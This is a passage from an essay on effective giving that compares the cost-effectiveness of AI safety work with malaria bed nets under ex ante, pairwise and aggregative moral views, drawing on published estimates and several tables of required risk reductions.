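The other useful benchmark is a person who will almost certainly die without help and almost certainly live with it, like Curran's Arthur. Under the ex ante rule, this person's complaint is nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death, and about 150 times as strong as that of a child without a bed net.

Under the ex post rule, the nets come close to this second benchmark. A donor who spends $5,000 buys about 830 additional nets and prevents 1.2 deaths on average. If the deaths are independent, the chance of saving at least one person is about 70 per cent, rising to 99 per cent for a donor who spends $19,000. So the ex post complaint against withholding even a modest gift is nearly as strong as the patient's, whereas the ex ante complaint stays at 0.65 per cent however many nets the donor buys.

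### The break-even point for two people

Exposure already allows for the chance that a person dies of something else before AI arrives. If a programme removes some share of the AI risk, it lowers a person's chance of death by that share of her exposure. Her complaint is stronger than the child's when

share of the AI risk removed × her exposure > the child's risk reduction.

With nets as the alternative, the right-hand side is 0.65 per cent. Someone with an exposure of 5 per cent therefore has the stronger complaint only if the programme removes more than 13 per cent of the risk (0.65 ÷ 5). The formula can also be applied to years of life, using that person's expected years lost to AI instead of their exposure, and the average years a net gives a child instead of the child's risk reduction. A Malian two-year-old has about 63 years ahead of her, so a net gives her about five months on average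 (0.65 per cent of 63 years).

The most AI safety work can do for a person is eliminate her risk of being killed by AI. If that risk is below 0.65 per cent, the child without a bed net has the stronger complaint even if safety work would eliminate the risk completely. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1 per cent, so on their estimate no improvement in safety research would change the ranking.

A dying patient whom aid would almost certainly save has a stronger complaint than anyone AI safety work could plausibly protect. The complaint of the 23-year-old man with a 3.7 per cent risk of being killed by AI could be at most a twenty-seventh as strong as the patient's. For someone born in 2001 with the 35 per cent risk from the 2023 simulation, the limit is about a third. A person's complaint could equal the patient's only if AI were certain to kill her and the safety programme were certain to prevent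 it, and the number of people on each side would then decide between them.

Counting the years of life saved weakens this result when the patient is old. Rescuing a British patient of 75 saves about twelve years. If AI arrives in 2031 with a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, a British child of five loses 18 years of life expectancy, and a programme that removed 70 per cent of the risk would give the child slightly more years than the rescue gives the patient. AI work still never outweighs rescuing a dying child.

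The next table applies both versions of the formula to British people of three ages. The first figure in each cell is the share of the AI risk that a programme must remove to beat one child's net if all deaths count equally, and the second is the share if years of life count instead. "Never" means that removing all of the risk would not be enough. The table omits a 0.1 per cent chance of death because every cell would read "never".

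| Chance that AI kills on arrival | Age in 2026 | Arrival in 2031 | Arrival in 2041 | Arrival in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 65% / 57% | 65% / 66% | 66% / never |
| 1% | 30 | 65% / 87% | 66% / never | 76% / never |
| 1% | 75 | 76% / never | never / never | never / never |
| 5% | 5 | 13% / 11% | 13% / 13% | 13% / 22% |
| 5% | 30 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 22% | 15% / 59% |
| 5% | 75 | 15% / never | 35% / never | never / never |
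| 25% | 5 | 2.6% / 2.3% | 2.6% / 2.7% | 2.7% / 4.4% |
| 25% | 30 | 2.6% / 3.5% | 2.6% / 4.4% | 3.0% / 12% |
| 25% | 75 | 3.1% / 21% | 7.0% / never | never / never |

The probability of death matters most. Raising it from 1 to 25 per cent divides the required share by 25 in every row. The date hardly affects a child's figures when counting only deaths. When counting years of life, however, a delay from 2031 to 2066 more than triples the required share for a person of 30.

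Under non-aggregation, the choice depends on the strongest complaint, so the relevant rows are those for the five-year-old. AI work needs to remove only a few per cent of the risk if the safety leaders' estimate of 25 per cent is right, but about two-thirds of it if the risk is 1 per cent. These figures are for a British child. A Malian five-year-old has fewer years to lose, so with a 5 per cent risk and arrival in 2041, AI work would need to remove 17 per cent of the risk instead of 13.

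Under limited aggregation, if complaints a tenth as strong as the child's count, a programme needs to remove only a tenth of each share in the table before the billions of people at risk from AI can add their complaints together. At a 5 per cent chance of death, that is about 1.3 per cent of the risk for most people. Francis's theory sets no such minimum because it counts every risk of death, however small.

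### Earlier estimates of the cost per living person saved

People who judge risks by total deaths have tried several times to estimate the cost of saving living people from AI. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland roughly estimated the cost per life saved at $375 for AI safety and $4,500 for bednets, leaving out everyone not yet born. For AI he combined Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk this century with an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1 per cent of that risk. Lifland assumed thirty years of spending, so $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save eight million lives on average.

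Lifland thought figures this rough could not separate causes within a factor of ten or a hundred of each other, so he did not conclude that AI safety was more cost-effective than global health aid. He also thought that putting extinction risk far ahead of other causes probably required concern for future people. His readers gave further reasons for caution.

Several commenters doubted that the money would achieve so much. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought that, given the projects available, the effect of spending was much lower than 80,000 Hours had estimated. If it were twelve times lower, the advantage over nets would disappear. Another commenter expected the world to spend tens of billions on extinction risks in the coming decades, so that an additional donation would achieve perhaps ten to a hundred times less than the first billion. That would raise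 Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life.

Another objection was that the people who count under this view will age and die as the century passes. This effect is real but smaller than the other two. If the whole risk fell in 2066, 57 per cent of today's population would still be alive, and the cost per life would rise from $375 to about $660. The loss would average only about 13 years of life per person now alive, so the cost would be about $29 per year of life. Nets cost about $70 per year of life, at $4,100 per death averted and about sixty years gained for each. Ageing therefore cuts Lifland's advantage over nets from twelvefold to less than threefold.

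Lifland's row for work on extinction risks in general, at $125 to $1,250 per life, had a different weakness. It came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay to reduce risk by a given amount, and a reader pointed out that this does not show that any project achieves the reduction at that price.

Four years earlier, Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, had reached a much less favourable figure by assuming a much smaller risk. He supposed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a programme that spends $1 billion a year to remove 1 per cent of that year's risk. Assuming that 7.6 billion people would each lose 32.5 years, he found an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is about 130 times what nets cost per year of life, though he noted that it compared well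 with health care spending in rich countries.

Lewis's 32.5 years is too low because he subtracted the average age from life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached 38 can expect to live to an older age than the average newborn. Using the 45 years that the average person now has left would lower his cost by more than a quarter. His assumption about risk affects the cost far more. If the risk is 5 per cent by 2050, or about 0.2 per cent a year, which is twenty times his figure, the cost falls to about $460 per year of life, still more than six times that of nets. If the risk is 25 per cent within fifteen years, the cost is about $55, and AI safety costs slightly less than nets. These figures keep his assumption that a billion dollars removes 1 per cent of a year's risk, for which nobody has direct evidence.

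### A test that is much easier to pass

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the same volume as Curran's, Shulman and Thornley compare the cost of preventing catastrophes with what governments already pay to save lives. They start from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent over the next decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion and expect it to lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they consider 0.5 a better estimate.

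The package easily passes an ordinary American cost-benefit test. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $646 billion after heavy discounting for delay. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even if only they are counted.

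The $7 million is the value that American officials put on preventing one death among many people who each face a small risk. It is about 1,700 times what GiveWell expects to pay to prevent a death in the DRC, so someone choosing between AI safety and health charities cannot use it as a benchmark. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, which also starts from what people would pay to reduce their own risk, likewise argues that a donor who has already decided to give the money away should compare each option's cost per life saved.

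On that comparison the package does worse than nets. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about five million people worldwide at $80,000 each, and if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, it saves 25 million at $16,000. But most of the money goes to pandemic defences. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI and don't estimate what that part would achieve alone. On Ord's figures the AI risk over a decade is about one percentage point, so the $10 billion would have to remove about 5 per cent of that risk to match the nets. On Shulman and Thornley's more optimistic estimate, the whole package removes about 27 per cent of the total risk. If the $10 billion removed the same share of the AI risk, each life saved would cost about $700.

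The result is less favourable to AI safety when measured person by person. If the full $400 billion package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each person's chance of death would fall by about 0.28 points. A bed net lowers the chance of death by more than twice as much for the child who sleeps under it. A government could therefore have an excellent case for the spending by its own accounting, even though no citizen denied it would have as strong a complaint as a child denied a net.

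### Five thousand dollars, a billion, and a hundred billion

Extra money for nets mostly reaches more children, while extra money for AI safety further lowers the same people's risk, so the effect of budget size on their ranking depends on the view of aggregation. Suppose AI arrives in 2041 with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths among people now alive would then be about 360 million. The table shows the share of the AI risk a gift must remove to beat nets costing $4,100 per life saved, and the share it would remove at the 80,000 Hours rate of $3 billion for each 1 per cent.

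| Budget | Lives saved by nets | Needed if the strongest complaint decides | Needed if complaints a tenth as strong count | Needed if all deaths add up | Removed at the 80,000 Hours rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.2 | 13% | 1.3% | 1 part in 300 million | 1 part in 60 million |
| $1 billion | 243,000 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.07% | 0.33% |
| $100 billion | 24 million | 13% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33% |

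A $5,000 gift to AI safety saves about six people on average, and the same amount spent on nets saves about one, so AI safety does better if we add up deaths. But the AI gift improves a five-year-old's chance of survival by less than one in a billion, while the net improves the other child's chance by 1 in 150. On any view that sets a minimum strength for complaints, a private donor cannot justify choosing AI safety at this budget unless the gift counts as part of a larger programme.

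A billion dollars is a realistic sum for a large funder. Coefficient Giving (2026), the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. At the 80,000 Hours rate, a billion spent on AI safety would still save five times as many people as the nets. But each person's chance of death would fall by only about 1 in 6,000, about a fortieth of the reduction the child gets from a net, so limited aggregation with a threshold of one tenth would exclude everyone's complaint.

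The strict pairwise comparison can favour AI safety if $100 billion is spent. Removing a third of a 5 per cent risk lowers each child's chance of death by 1.7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a net. This assumes that the last billion works as well as the first, which few people in the field believe. If $100 billion achieved only ten times as much as $1 billion, it would remove 3.3 per cent of the risk. AI safety would then lose the pairwise comparison, because its benefit to each child would be about a quarter of a net's.

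Nets also become less cost-effective as the budget grows. GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which the first million dollars goes to the places with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next two million go elsewhere, at $8,000 per life. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports the same pattern, with the larger grant extending to provinces closer to GiveWell's minimum standard. That standard is 6 times the value of giving poor people cash, and GiveWell rates the DRC grant at 16 times. A project that only just qualified would cost about $11,000 per life if it had the same mix of benefits as the DRC grant.

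The Against Malaria Foundation could not spend $100 billion on nets. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the charity's shortfall for 2026 at about $200 million, and saving 24 million lives would mean preventing all the world's malaria deaths for forty years. At $11,000 a life, $100 billion would save about nine million people. AI safety would then save more if it removed more than 2.5 per cent of the risk. The 3.3 per cent in the pessimistic case would be enough, whether one adds up deaths or uses limited aggregation.

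A very large aid budget, unlike small gifts, could also strengthen one child's complaint by protecting her for longer. Nets in the DRC wear out after about 18 months, and campaigns come 30 to 40 months apart. GiveWell has set aside $54 million for second campaigns in five provinces to shorten the time some children go without protection. A child who slept under a good net from birth to her fifth birthday would gain about 2.2 percentage points rather than 0.65, using the yearly risk above. At a 5 per cent exposure, an AI programme would have to remove 44 per cent of the risk to match that.

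With enough money for vaccines, medicine and clean water as well, aid could at most remove a child's whole risk of dying before five, which GiveWell puts at 8.4 per cent in the DRC. No rich country has reduced this risk to zero, but a programme that removed most of it would do more for one Congolese child than eliminating a 5 per cent risk from AI. If the risk from AI were 25 per cent, safety work would have to remove up to a third of it to do as much for the child.

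### How much effort a given reduction would take

Some forecasters think in terms of doublings of effort instead of dollars. An American university student who published a calculator in 2026 for comparing careers assumed, following a forum commenter's guess, that each doubling of all the safety research ever done would remove 5 per cent of the remaining risk. The student said this was the input they were least sure of. On this assumption, the effort needed depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. To beat the net on the pairwise comparison for a child of five, total effort would have to reach about 1.4 times what it has been so far if AI is 25 per cent likely to kill her, about six and a half times if the probability is 5 per cent, and more than a million times if it is 1 per cent.

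The calculator's main result was that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. That figure depends on counting about 90 billion people, most of whom do not exist yet. Counting only the eight billion now alive would divide it by about eleven, to less than $500,000 a year. The student had also used a 0.75 per cent risk of catastrophe and credited it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25 per cent. Correcting this multiplies the result by 33. The student now recommends that people enter their own numbers.

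*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a far more optimistic estimate, that a median safety researcher lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 31 in a million over a career. If such a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, the researcher would save about 250,000 lives in expectation, roughly as many as a billion dollars spent on nets. But the career would lower each person's risk of death by only 1 in 32,000, about 200 times less than a net does for a child. Someone who adds up deaths and someone who compares individual complaints in pairs can therefore accept the same estimate and reach opposite conclusions about whether the research or the nets should take priority.

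### How weak the evidence is

All these prices depend on the share of the risk that safety work removes, and researchers have no way to measure that share. For nets, GiveWell has randomised trials from several countries, surveys of hundreds of thousands of households, and a before-and-after comparison that it paid an independent researcher to repeat. For AI safety, researchers cannot observe a prevented catastrophe or compare our world with similar ones that lacked the programme.

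In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for published estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation lowers the risk of extinction by so much". The researcher Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce one with anything like GiveWell's rigour, because the inputs would be guesses, readers would disagree about them, and small changes to them would change the answer a lot. He still thought people should make such estimates more often.

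Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before funding AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes too fast for an estimate to stay useful. Methods go in and out of fashion within a few years, whereas she believed one of the health studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating effects separately for each broad view of how AI will develop. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, uses cost-effectiveness estimates when choosing grants, and the funding platform Manifund later published an analysis of AI safety channels on YouTube. Neither provides the missing estimate, because the number of viewers reached or researchers trained doesn't show how much the danger falls.

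Not knowing the size of an effect doesn't justify entering zero. Someone who thinks a large programme has a one-in-ten chance of removing 20 per cent of the risk, and would otherwise remove none, should enter the average, 2 per cent. But the average must also include the chance that safety work does harm. A commenter on the student's calculator believed that much past research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If the same programme also had a one-in-ten chance of raising the risk by 10 per cent, the average would drop to 1 per cent. In the table for a 5 per cent chance of death, that is too little for safety work to overtake global health aid under limited aggregation with a threshold of one tenth, though it is still more than enough for someone who adds up deaths when the budget is a billion dollars.

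The benefit of nets is less uncertain than that of AI safety work. GiveWell's middle range for the cost-effectiveness of the DRC grant runs from about a third of its best guess to about a third above it. Varying the child's benefit across a similar range would change each share in the table of ages and dates by the same proportion. The uncertainty about AI safety spans several factors of ten and includes the possibility that the work does net harm. Donors who dislike uncertainty about whether a gift does any good therefore have a further reason to prefer nets, but that reason is separate from the strength of anyone's complaint.

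### If AI later kills the children whom nets save

A net gives a child fewer extra years than the figures above assume if an AI catastrophe later kills her. The correction is small unless the catastrophe is both likely and soon. With a 5 per cent chance of death in 2041, the Malian two-year-old's gain from not dying of malaria falls from about 63 years to 61. With a 25 per cent chance in 2031, it falls to about 49, and the share of the risk that a programme must remove on behalf of a British five-year-old falls from 2.3 per cent to 1.8. Only a near-certain catastrophe would change the comparison much. If AI were sure to kill everyone in 2031, a net that saved the Malian child's life today would give her about five years.

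A good outcome also calls for a correction, which should raise the value of nets. The student's calculator instead cuts their value to a tenth if AI goes well, on the assumption that AI would soon have ended malaria anyway. But a net protects a child for about 18 months, and a child it saves from dying in 2028 could live to benefit from a cure in 2033 and from any longer life that AI makes possible.

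The longer life raises her loss from either death, so it changes the comparison only modestly. If survivors live another 1,400 years and the chance of death in 2041 is 5 per cent, a programme must remove between 12 and 13 per cent of the AI risk to do more for her than a net, down from about 16 per cent.
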